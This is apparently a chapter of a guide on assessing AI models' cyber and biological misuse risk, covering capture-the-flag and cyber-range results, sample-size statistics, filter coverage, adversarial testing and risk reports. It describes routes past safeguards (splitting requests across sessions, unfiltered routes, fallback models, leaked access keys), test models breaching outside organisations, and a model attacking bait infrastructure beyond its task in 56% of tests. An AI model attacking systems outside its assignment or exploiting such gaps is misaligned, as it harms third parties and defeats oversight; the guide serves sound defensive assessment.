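In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the model gets a small system with a deliberately planted weakness. A program checks the answer, so marking takes little effort and an assessor can compare many models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that no model could complete its expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

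AISI also estimates how long each puzzle would take a human expert, and uses these estimates to calculate the length of puzzle that a model solves 80% of the time. In February 2026 it found that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Only six of the puzzles would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with tightly limited compute. The suite can therefore no longer show how much better the next model is.

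A puzzle tests one skill at a time and is known in advance to have a solution. A model that fails easy puzzles is unlikely to carry out an intrusion, but one that solves hard puzzles may still be unable to navigate a real network.

### Flaws in real software

A more realistic test gives the model current software with no planted weaknesses. To succeed, the model may have to find a "zero-day", a flaw that the software's maintainers don't know about.

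The security company Irregular has 226 such challenges in its FrontierCyber suite. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them (38%) and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Neither solved any in the most difficult group. Astra solved 39% of the challenges that Irregular had predicted would be hard but only 30% of the medium ones, so an assessor shouldn't assume that failure at one difficulty level means failure at the next.

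The test conditions affect how serious a finding is. Astra found a flaw in part of a common browser and wrote working attack code for it, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer. Under ordinary settings, an attacker would need another flaw to get past the sandbox, so a report that said only that the model had "broken a browser" would be misleading.

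Tests that use publicly known flaws have a different weakness, because the model may have read about those flaws in training. Astra scored 100% on one of these tests, ExploitBench. OpenAI was concerned about this and built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Memorised answers may explain some of the drop, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit.

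These tests stop once the attack code works, but a real attacker also has to reach the vulnerable machine, move on to others and avoid being noticed. The tests also leave the assessor knowing about unfixed flaws in widely used software. Irregular withheld the technical details and is reporting the flaws to those who can fix them. A client should agree beforehand who will report any flaws and how quickly.

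### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to complete a chain of steps. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Another range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

After Mythos Preview completed both earlier ranges, AISI built a harder one, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route to the goal. It took five months to build, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI told the models to obtain a particular administrator's credentials and gave them no hints. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.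 The Zero Energy run counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Range | Model | Runs solved | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
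| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The figure of just over five hours in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) is for the fastest run.

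### What ten attempts can show

The table gives exact 95% binomial intervals. For 3 successes in 10, the lower limit is the true success rate at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. This interval runs from 7% to 65%, so the result is consistent with a model that rarely succeeds and with one that succeeds more than half the time.

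The rise from 3 of 10 to 6 of 10 is also weak evidence that the later version of Mythos Preview was better. If the two versions were equally good, Fisher's exact test gives about a 37% chance of a gap at least this large. The stronger evidence is that the later version completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier one failed to do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics played down the alarm over Mythos because GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks. GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos each solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, but with so few runs, one could easily be twice as reliable as the other.

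Clients most often misread a result of no successes. If a model's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

A model that failed all ten attempts could still have a success rate of about a quarter, at 95% one-sided confidence. The table gives 31% for the same result because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error at each end. To rule out a success rate above 5% at the same one-sided confidence, the assessor would need 59 failures and no successes. If each failed run cost $168, as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run did, the 59 runs would cost about $10,000.

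A low success rate may not mean low risk either, since an attacker can try again. At 7% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is about a half. A real company might notice early failures and block later attempts, which is another reason to test against defenders.

As in the novices' laboratory trial, measuring partial progress is useful when few attempts succeed. In the April runs on The Last Ones, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16. These averages are more informative than the number of full completions, because the difference between Mythos Preview's three and Opus 4.6's none could easily be due to chance.

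None of these intervals applies to other networks. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, which shows only that it would probably solve that network again under the same conditions.

### How far a range resembles a real company

AISI calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of the models' abilities, because better tools, bigger budgets or a human guide could improve the scores. But the models might do worse against a real company, because Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though it didn't give them login details.

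Other differences make the range harder to break into than many real networks, which often contain old equipment and careless users. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. But he said the result was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

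The limited evidence on evasion suggests that models have improved much less at avoiding detection than at breaking into systems. In Irregular's set of 22 short tasks, Astra averaged 52% on the tasks that test avoiding detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 100% on the other tasks. The evasion averages must be based on only a few tasks.

A client that can afford a range test should ask for it to include detection tools and a person watching the alerts. The assessor can then report how long the model worked before the first alert. If a run takes 15 hours and the first alert comes within an hour, a security team has at least 14 hours to respond, but if it comes in the last hour, the team will probably be too late.

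AISI did not measure uplift. In biology, novices using the models did worse than the models alone. The gap is probably smaller in hacking, because a model with the right tools can do the work itself and the user may only need to give it a target. A model's score on a cyber range is a reasonable guide to uplift for a product that connects the model to tools and a network, but a poor one for a bank's coding assistant that only suggests text, or for a product with safeguards that a novice can't get past.

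### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the top level of its framework. It designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, its first designation at that level.

Besides the ExploitBench scores, OpenAI reported expert-led tests of Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in both and combined them into two attacks. One escaped the browser's sandbox, and the other gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system. During the benchmark tests, Astra also found and used two more zero-days, which OpenAI was reporting to the maintainers.

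The evidence is impressive but doesn't quite match the wording of the threshold. One part of the threshold requires working attacks on "many" hardened critical systems without human intervention. OpenAI described two such targets and didn't explain how much its experts guided the model. Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on its evaluation, found that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two companies used different targets and may mean different things by "hardened".

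A model can also meet the threshold by devising new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal. Three months later, Zero Energy came much closer to testing this condition, and AISI saw both models design experiments and build their own tools. With that result, the designation looks sound, although the range had no defenders.

OpenAI had incentives both for and against the designation. It obliged the company to strengthen safeguards, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. But calling a model dangerous also makes it sound powerful. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*, Javvad Malik of the security company KnowBe4 complains of "one-upmanship" among AI vendors.

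Deploying firms should also check which version of Astra the evidence covers. OpenAI ran the benchmarks with the access it gives approved defenders under the Daybreak Blue programme, so the results apply more directly to a security company in that programme than to a firm with the ordinary product.

### Tests that reached real organisations

If a test environment is unexpectedly connected to the outside world, the model can use its test tools to attack other people's systems. The model has less reason to be careful if it has been told that everything it sees is simulated.

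In late July 2026 Irregular told Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that their models had breached outside systems during its tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular described all the cases as one issue. Irregular's test environment was meant to be cut off from the internet, but a configuration error had left it connected.

The companies' accounts differ on who was responsible:

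- **Anthropic**, whose models breached three organisations, blamed a misunderstanding between itself and its evaluation partner. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access.
- **OpenAI** described a misconfigured test environment, through which its models reached the website of an unidentified institution.
- **Meta** put the blame on Irregular. Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, quote its spokesman as saying that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had given the model access.
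- **Irregular** acknowledged an "evaluation-environment issue" and said that no model had escaped from a sandbox or done anything sophisticated.

Google was the last of the four to disclose its case. On 7 August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular had declined to say whether any other clients were affected. Irregular later said it had already told Google by then. It may have felt bound by confidentiality. To prevent this, the client should agree in the contract that the assessor may warn anyone whose systems a test has touched, and should set a deadline for telling the public.

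In OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, an agent used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, according to *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026). Closing an open connection would have prevented the Irregular cases, but not this one. OpenAI disclosed in August that AISI had detected unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation.

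#### The precautions that followed

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation, network controls and monitoring. It held back certain larger training runs for longer. OpenAI also built a test with bait targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the bait in 56% of tests. Astra never did, but how much that rules out depends on how many tests were run.

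Irregular said it was writing a white paper on containment and running cyber evaluations safely. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access and monitored the models' actions to keep them within the test. These precautions didn't prevent the configuration error inside the range, which could distort a score, but they kept the error from exposing anyone outside.

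A client can ask its assessor for similar measures. The assessor should remove the test environment's outside connection, then have someone who didn't build the environment try to escape it before the first run. A second barrier should still hold if the first fails. Someone should watch the runs live and be able to stop them, because checking the logs the next morning would only reveal problems after they had happened.

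The laboratory-assistant company needs only a small part of this testing, to check that its assistant can't run code or reach outside networks. The assessor should attempt a harmless outside connection from within the finished product rather than rely on the settings alone, since the models in Irregular's tests were also supposed to be offline.

### Weighing a looser filter

A company that sells a code-review tool to other businesses has good reason to want a model with looser filters. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse, and that a flagged task will stop if a customer's software is calling the model directly. If that happens during an overnight scan, the tool may miss a serious flaw.

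To measure the benefit, the company should run the same past reviews through both filters. If the ordinary filter stops 40 of 200 reviews and the looser one stops 6, the looser filter allows 34 more reviews to be completed. The company should credit it only with flaws that the tool would otherwise have missed, and only once the customer has repaired them. Until then, the company is storing a list of ways into its customers' systems that would be valuable to attackers.

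To estimate the added misuse, the assessor should put a malicious customer's likely requests through the same comparison.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows which facts matter most. Suppose that the looser filter leads to the repair of 200 more flaws a year, and that one in 1,000 of those flaws would otherwise have led to a break-in. The looser filter then prevents 0.2 break-ins a year. Suppose also that two of the company's 500 customers are malicious, and that the looser filter gives each a 10% chance per year of carrying out a break-in they couldn't otherwise have managed. It then also causes 0.2 break-ins a year, which cancels the benefit.

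If the company checks that customers control the code they upload, and this stops three in four malicious customers, the harm falls to 0.05. If customers repair only half of the extra flaws, the benefit falls to 0.1. The company can influence both figures more easily than it can find out exactly how capable the model is.

The calculation treats all break-ins as equal, but one that shuts down a hospital is far worse than an average one. It also weighs gains for paying customers against harm to people who never agreed to the risk. The company should therefore set some limits that apply however large the benefit. For instance, the tool could find flaws and suggest repairs for every vetted customer. It could write working attack code only for customers who have proved that they own the system, and only for use on an isolated copy. OpenAI similarly trains Astra to refuse more when an account looks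 risky.

The balance will change as open-weight models improve. Haigh expects them to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, citing AISI's reporting that they trail the best models by four to six months. After that, a malicious customer will gain less from the company's looser filter, because attackers will be able to download a comparable model and remove its safeguards. Defenders will also have lost their head start, so the looser filter is most useful to both honest and malicious customers in the months before open-weight models catch up. The company should approve it for a fixed period of a few months, starting with its best-known customers, and repeat the comparison before renewing.

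## Testing safeguards and estimating the remaining risk

Capability tests show what help the laboratory assistant could give a malicious user. How often such a user would get that help depends on the safeguards in the finished product and on the people who respond to alerts.

An assessor can measure four things about these safeguards. Coverage is the share of traffic that a safeguard checks. The miss rate is the share of harmful requests that get past it, and the false-block rate is the share of legitimate requests that it stops. Time to detection is the time from the start of misuse until somebody notices it.

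### Coverage and the gap in Anthropic's filters

The assessor should first check which traffic the filters cover, because a filter's accuracy makes no difference to traffic that never reaches it. Anthropic disclosed a large failure of this kind in its August 2026 risk report. Its biological-weapons filters are classifiers, separate programs that read a conversation and block it if it looks dangerous. Anthropic first deployed models with these filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

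A setting meant only for internal use had turned off the blocking. It had also turned off the logging, so no reviewer saw the conversations that the filters would have flagged. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of them couldn't have screened out even the relative novices covered by Anthropic's CB-1 threshold. Anthropic thinks a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of these vendors before April 2026.

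After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from exercises in which testers tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen exercise transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use.

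Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it now thinks it more likely that other gaps like this one exist. It raised its rating of chemical and biological weapons risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible", according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026). It also corrected its February rating, because its report that month had not considered the feedback platforms.

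The review is fairly good evidence because it covered every message, but its strength depends on how much harmful material Sonnet 5 failed to flag. The exercises can help check this, because the testers knew which of their conversations were meant to be harmful and could count how many the model had flagged. Reading a random sample of unflagged exchanges would be less useful. If staff read 3,000 and found no misuse, one in every 1,000 unflagged exchanges could still involve misuse, or 133,000 in total.

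Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if someone claimed to have got around the filters, there would be a good chance that they had used a route the filters didn't cover rather than tricking the filters. Outside testers who attacked only the public version of Claude would never have found this gap, however skilled they were.

For the laboratory assistant, the assessor should therefore list every route to the model, including trial accounts, support staff's accounts and the planning software. It can then use each route to send a harmless phrase that the company has set its filter to block, and check that the filter blocks and logs it. If this test shows that plans revised by the planning software bypass the filter, and those plans make up 10% of traffic, the filter covers only 90% of traffic, even though the settings page shows that it is on.

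Exemptions from safeguards need the same check. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes new controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections. A smaller company can at least give each exemption an owner and an end date.

### Refusals and filters

To test refusals and filters, the assessor needs a set of requests that specialists have already sorted into harmful and legitimate. Openly harmful requests make the test too easy. For example, Google reported in September 2026 that someone had asked its Gemini model for a complete guide to making weaponised biological agents (Capital FM, *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons*, 2026), a request that any working filter should stop. The technician in the company's threat model would present the project as ordinary research, so the test needs harmful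 requests written that way, along with legitimate ones that look similar.

The assessor should score whole projects as well as single messages, because a filter that checks one message at a time could score well in a test and still miss a malicious project split across many messages. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian hacker who made openly malicious requests. Claude refused nine out of ten of them, but its safeguards were less consistent when the hacker split the work into smaller pieces across several sessions.

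If 10 of 200 harmful test requests get past the filter, the measured miss rate is 5%, with a 95% interval from 2.4% to 9%. That interval accounts only for chance variation, not for malicious users who are better at disguising requests than the people who wrote the test. The assessor should report results for the model's refusals and the filter separately as well as together, because the company could lose the protection of the refusals when it changes models.

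Blocked legitimate work is easier to measure, because the company has thousands of real requests from its trial. Suppose its 4,000 users send 100,000 requests a month and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, or 12,000 a year. If the filter also stops 38 harmful requests in that year, only about one in 300 blocked requests is harmful. Staff who spent five minutes reviewing each one would need about 1,000 hours a year, and they might stop reading carefully after a few hundred false alarms.

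Users can't always tell when a safeguard has blocked their work. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in June to tell people when it rejects or downgrades a request on national-security grounds. Without such a notice, a scientist may take a poor answer for the model's best effort and never report the mistaken block. The company should pass these notices on to its own users and count them.

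### Vetting, tools and monitoring

Anthropic has said that it manually vets customers who want exemptions from its filters, checking whether the organisation is legitimate, complies with its policies and keeps information secure. These checks are sensible, but they cover organisations, not individual users. The laboratory-assistant company has the same limitation, because laboratory managers create the user accounts. An assessor can test the company's vetting by applying for access in the name of a made-up laboratory, with the chief operating officer's permission. To test how well managers control accounts, the assessor can ask a sample of real laboratories for their staff lists and look for accounts that belong to nobody on them.

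The assessor should test each limit on tools by trying the forbidden action in a harmless form, such as asking the planning software to book equipment that the user isn't allowed to use. It should also check what happens after the filter blocks a conversation. If the user can paste the same plan directly into the planning software and have it checked there, the block only delays them briefly.

To test the monitoring, the assessor can plant scripted, harmless conversations that should trigger an alert, without warning the staff who handle alerts. The assessor then records when the alert appears, when a person reads it and when someone suspends the account. Some of these conversations should take place on a Friday evening. If an alert appears within a minute but nobody reads it until Monday, detection takes more than two days. The assistant could finish a plan in that time, although the company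 could still warn the laboratory before anyone carried it out.

In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had obtained an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. It responded quickly, closing off their access within 90 minutes, but The Next Web reports that the route had been open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview without the blocking filters for biology.

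### Adversarial testing

Adversarial testers should know how the safeguards work and attack all of them together. The assessor should give them a fixed number of hours and report how long the first success took, what help they obtained, and whether monitoring detected them. Failed attempts are also informative if monitoring detected them early. Successful methods belong in the restricted annex.

Test results depend heavily on who does the testing. According to Mowshowitz, the August risk report shows that the UK's AI Security Institute has been much better at finding new ways past Anthropic's filters than Anthropic's other sources, which include a bug bounty programme that pays outsiders for reports. A bug bounty that produces few or no reports is therefore weak evidence that a filter is sound. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says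 government testers' national security expertise helps them evaluate particular attacks. Most deploying firms lack access to such testers, so they should be cautious when a small commercial team finds no weaknesses.

Anthropic and Mowshowitz also disagree about what counts as a serious failure. Anthropic concentrates on "universal" methods, which get past its filters for a wide range of harmful requests, because it thinks sustained help adds more risk than a single answer. Mowshowitz objects that someone may be stuck on only one or two problems, so a single good answer could matter a great deal. The objection seems right for the laboratory assistant, because its threat model has a single bottleneck, practical know-how. The testers should count any answer that gets the technician past that bottleneck as a serious failure.

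### When legitimate and harmful research look alike

Measuring a miss rate requires knowing which requests are harmful. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes five biology cases in which even the company's own investigators could not be sure.

In one case, a scientist wanted help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The project would have looked for mutations that make the virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such research can help in designing vaccines, but it can also produce a more dangerous virus. Anthropic's filter blocked the request, and investigators became more concerned when they saw that a military institute would do the research.

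Two other cases involved the design of venoms and toxins, mostly for medical purposes such as painkillers. The filter let almost all of this through. Anthropic says this was by design, because the filter exists to stop novices from making known weapons, not to judge new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. An assessor who counted these conversations as misses would be testing the filter on a task it wasn't built for. They still show a gap in protection, which the report should describe separately.

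Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in these cases intended any harm. It says it banned the accounts in the toxin cases for breaking its rules on supported regions. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Some commentary on the cases goes further than the evidence. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before publication, called them examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers at work.

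Anthropic concludes that filters can't both permit the beneficial work and stop the harmful work, and that the most advanced biological abilities can be offered safely only to trusted users. The cases support the first conclusion well, but the second is less certain, because a scientist who unknowingly works for a weapons programme could answer every vetting question honestly and pass. Anthropic points out that the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed that their work was basic or defensive.

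#### Access through another company's platform

The chikungunya request came through a platform that resold access to AI models to dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The platform routed its traffic through the United States and used a service with "zero data retention", so no record of the conversations remains. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform sent it to another developer's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator returned within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partner companies that kept no records.

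In another case, an account that appeared to belong to a single user was relaying requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The filter didn't block it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

The laboratory-assistant company operates openly and vets its customers, but it looks rather similar to the developer, which sees one account with 4,000 unnamed people behind it. The developer can't tell whether two suspicious requests came from the same person, so the company has to look for patterns across each user's conversations. Thirty days of logs may not be enough. A researcher described in the misuse report planned bird flu experiments with Claude over several weeks and thousands of messages, and a company that deleted its logs after 30 days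 could lose the beginning of such a project.

The assessor should also ask what the product does when the developer's model refuses. If the company's engineers have added a second model as a backup to avoid annoying customers, they may have created the same way around the safeguards as the reseller did. Filters on the main model still have some value then, because they can push a malicious user towards less useful help. The bird-flu researcher had to use Anthropic's weakest models, which Anthropic thinks provided mostly clerical help.

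### An invented estimate

The assessor can use the rates for each layer to roughly estimate how much misuse would succeed. Success here means that a malicious user gets the help they wanted and nobody notices in time to intervene, whether or not the user goes on to make a weapon. All the figures below are invented.

Suppose that people make 200 harmful attempts a year. Of these, 20% get past vetting, the filter misses 5% of the ones that remain, and monitoring fails to detect half of those afterwards:

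200 × 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 1

One attempt a year succeeds on average. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a given year is about 63%.

This calculation assumes that the filter works as well on people who pass vetting as on everyone else. That is unlikely, because someone who can pass for a working scientist can probably also write a request that looks like ordinary science. If people who pass vetting get past the filter half the time, there are ten successes a year, even if vetting and monitoring work as well as before.

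The gap in coverage has a similar effect. If 10% of traffic skips the filter and the filter misses 5% of the rest, the overall miss rate is

0.10 + (0.90 × 0.05) = 14.5%

and successes rise to 2.9 a year. That assumes that harmful requests use the uncovered route no more often than other requests do. A malicious user who discovered it would use it every time.

| Invented case | Attempts past vetting | Get past the filter | Undetected | Successes a year |
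|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers work independently | 40 | 5% | 50% | 1 |
| 10% of traffic skips the filter | 40 | 14.5% | 50% | 2.9 |
| Those who pass vetting are skilled | 40 | 50% | 50% | 10 |
| All of them find the uncovered route | 40 | 100% | 50% | 20 |

The average pass rate for vetting also combines people with very different chances of passing. The technician has a genuine account and passes automatically, while an outsider has to steal a password first. The assessor should make a separate estimate for each threat model, because stronger passwords would not stop the technician.

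### What such an estimate can support

The estimate is most useful for comparing repairs. If 10% of traffic skips the filter and the filter misses 5% of the rest, improving the filter to miss 2.5% reduces the overall miss rate from 14.5% to 12.25%. Sending all traffic through the existing filter reduces it to 5%, and is probably cheaper. That ranking holds for any number of attempts, so the company can act on it without estimating that number.

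The total of one success a year is much less reliable. The assessor can measure the filter's miss rate on a test set, but can't count attempts that nobody noticed. If there could be anywhere from 20 to 2,000 attempts a year, 10% to 40% pass vetting, the filter misses 1% to 20%, and 30% to 80% go undetected, the estimate ranges from one success in about 170 years to 128 a year. A report that gave only the middle of that range would make the estimate look more certain than it is.

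Developers' own risk estimates can also span a wide range. For novel biological weapons, Anthropic's August report puts the chance that a given group makes a serious attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance that the attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, or releases it by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Mowshowitz, who reproduces these figures, reports overall estimates from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what the ranges give for ten such groups. The highest estimate is 400 times the lowest. Mowshowitz thinks several of the inputs are too low, especially for large states, and points out that the chance of success depends on how much AI helps.

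Even a very uncertain estimate can justify spending money if the harm is large enough. Anthropic calculates that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 would mean expected losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. But an estimate that falls below some round number doesn't show that a product is safe.

### Deploy, restrict, add safeguards or withhold

The company can launch the assistant as planned if the filter covers every route, the planning software gives a novice no clear advantage, and the relaxed filter lets through nothing harmful that the ordinary one would stop. The assistant will still carry some risk because the underlying model does. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, although it judged "with some uncertainty" that the model was below the novel-weapons threshold. Strong safeguards make a launch easier to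 defend when the capability evidence is unclear, provided somebody has checked that the safeguards are running.

Restricting access reduces the number of attempts and lets the company learn who its customers are. If identifying and vetting each user halved the number of harmful attempts, the first case in the table would fall from one success a year to 0.5. The malicious users who still got through would be more skilled on average, so the real reduction would probably be smaller. Restriction works best combined with monitoring of each user, which is easier when there are fewer users.

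Additional safeguards can also block legitimate work. If restoring the developer's ordinary filter raised the false-block rate from 1% to 8%, the company's customers would have 96,000 legitimate requests blocked a year instead of 12,000, and some would take their work to a product with weaker protection. The company could keep the relaxed filter for a few well-known laboratories whose work needs it. It would also have to retest whenever the developer changed its filter, since developers loosen filters as well as tighten them.

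Withholding the product, or the risky part of it, makes sense if its safety depends on a safeguard that nobody can test or repair in time. Withholding it reduces the risk from customers but not from staff and contractors. Contractors got hold of Claude Mythos Preview in April, when it wasn't available to the public. A company that postpones a launch should also close the test accounts and cancel the access keys.

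Suppose the assessor tests the laboratory assistant and finds that revised plans from the planning software skip the company's filter, and that five harmful requests get through only under the relaxed arrangement. The evidence on whether the planning software helps a novice is inconclusive. Engineers can send the revised plans through the filter within the two weeks set aside for repairs, and the assessor can retest that route. Following rules it set in advance, the company restores the ordinary filter and launches the assistant in March without the planning software. Some customers will complain about blocked requests, and the company can use those complaints to ask the developer for a narrower exemption, which the assessor would have to test before anyone switched it on.

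## Writing the report and judging whether it can be relied on

The laboratory-assistant company's managers can ask the assessor what a result means, but the hospital group probably can't, and neither can a new chief operating officer who reopens the question a year later. They will have only the written report, so they must be able to work out from it what the assessor tested and concluded, and how far to trust the conclusion.

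### An order for the report

The report should state the limits of the work before the results. Someone who first reads that the filter stopped nearly everything may not revise that impression when they learn ten pages later what the assessor couldn't test. The entries below continue the company's example with invented figures.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question and decision | Does the planning software clearly help a technician past the bottleneck? The chief operating officer decides whether to connect it in March 2027 |
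| Configuration | Assistant release 1.0 on one model version, under both the relaxed and the ordinary filter |
| Access and limits | Private copy of the product for four weeks; no access to the model without safeguards; no time for a trial with people |
| Methods | 50 harmless tasks, ten attempts at each in every arrangement; 200 disguised harmful requests; a check of every route to the model |
| Results | Software raised success by 8 percentage points (95% interval −2 to 18). Eight harmful requests passed the relaxed filter and three the ordinary one. Revised plans skipped the company's filter until engineers repaired the route |
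| Reasoning | Evidence on the software is inconclusive; the relaxed filter adds risk |
| Dissent | One of the two biologists thinks the software's help is real, because the gains came in the tasks closest to the bottleneck |
| Redactions | One passage on how the filter connects to the software; no effect on the conclusions |
| Recommendations | Restore the ordinary filter; keep the software disconnected until a trial with technicians; identify individual users |
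| Expiry | 31 August 2027, or earlier if the product or its users change |

Readers need the assessor to explain how a limit on the assessment affected its findings. When SecureBio has had too little access, its public reports say how this probably affected its judgement of the risk. Similarly, if the company's assessor had only four weeks, the report should say that this left no time to find out whether a technician could use the software's help.

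The report has to include the method because the interval in the results depends on it. Suppose the assistant succeeded in 40% of 500 attempts without the planning software and in 48% of 500 with it. If the assessor treats all the attempts as independent, the 95% interval for the gain runs from 2 to 14 points, and the software clearly helps. But each set of 500 consists of ten attempts at each of 50 tasks, and attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the test is closer to 50 observations than to 500. If the gain varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 35 points, the standard error is 35 ÷ √50, or about 5 points, and the interval runs from −2 to 18. The result is then inconclusive, and a different company launch rule applies.

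The biologist's dissent belongs in the report because it gives a reason somebody can check. The later trial could focus on the tasks the dissenting biologist had in mind, which an average of the two biologists' opinions would have hidden.

### Tracing the conclusion to its evidence

A reviewer of the whole risk argument starts from the conclusion and works backwards. The Frontier Model Forum says the reviewer needs specific safety claims, the evidence for each, the assumptions behind the claims, and the conditions under which the claims hold. The chapter on misaligned models in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report sets out eight numbered claims, most with supporting claims, and lists limitations separately, so an outsider can dispute the argument point by point.

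The laboratory-assistant company's main claim might be that, with the ordinary filter and without the planning software, its product gives the technician no more help than the developer's own product would. That depends on at least three others:

- **All traffic passes through the filter.** The assessor sent a harmless test phrase down every known route. This assumes that the list of routes is complete.
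- **The method library holds nothing that is hard to find elsewhere.** A specialist read a sample. This assumes that the rest of the library resembles it.
- **The developer's filter protects this product as well as the developer's own.** The assessor sent the same 200 requests to both. This assumes that the developer doesn't alter the filter afterwards.

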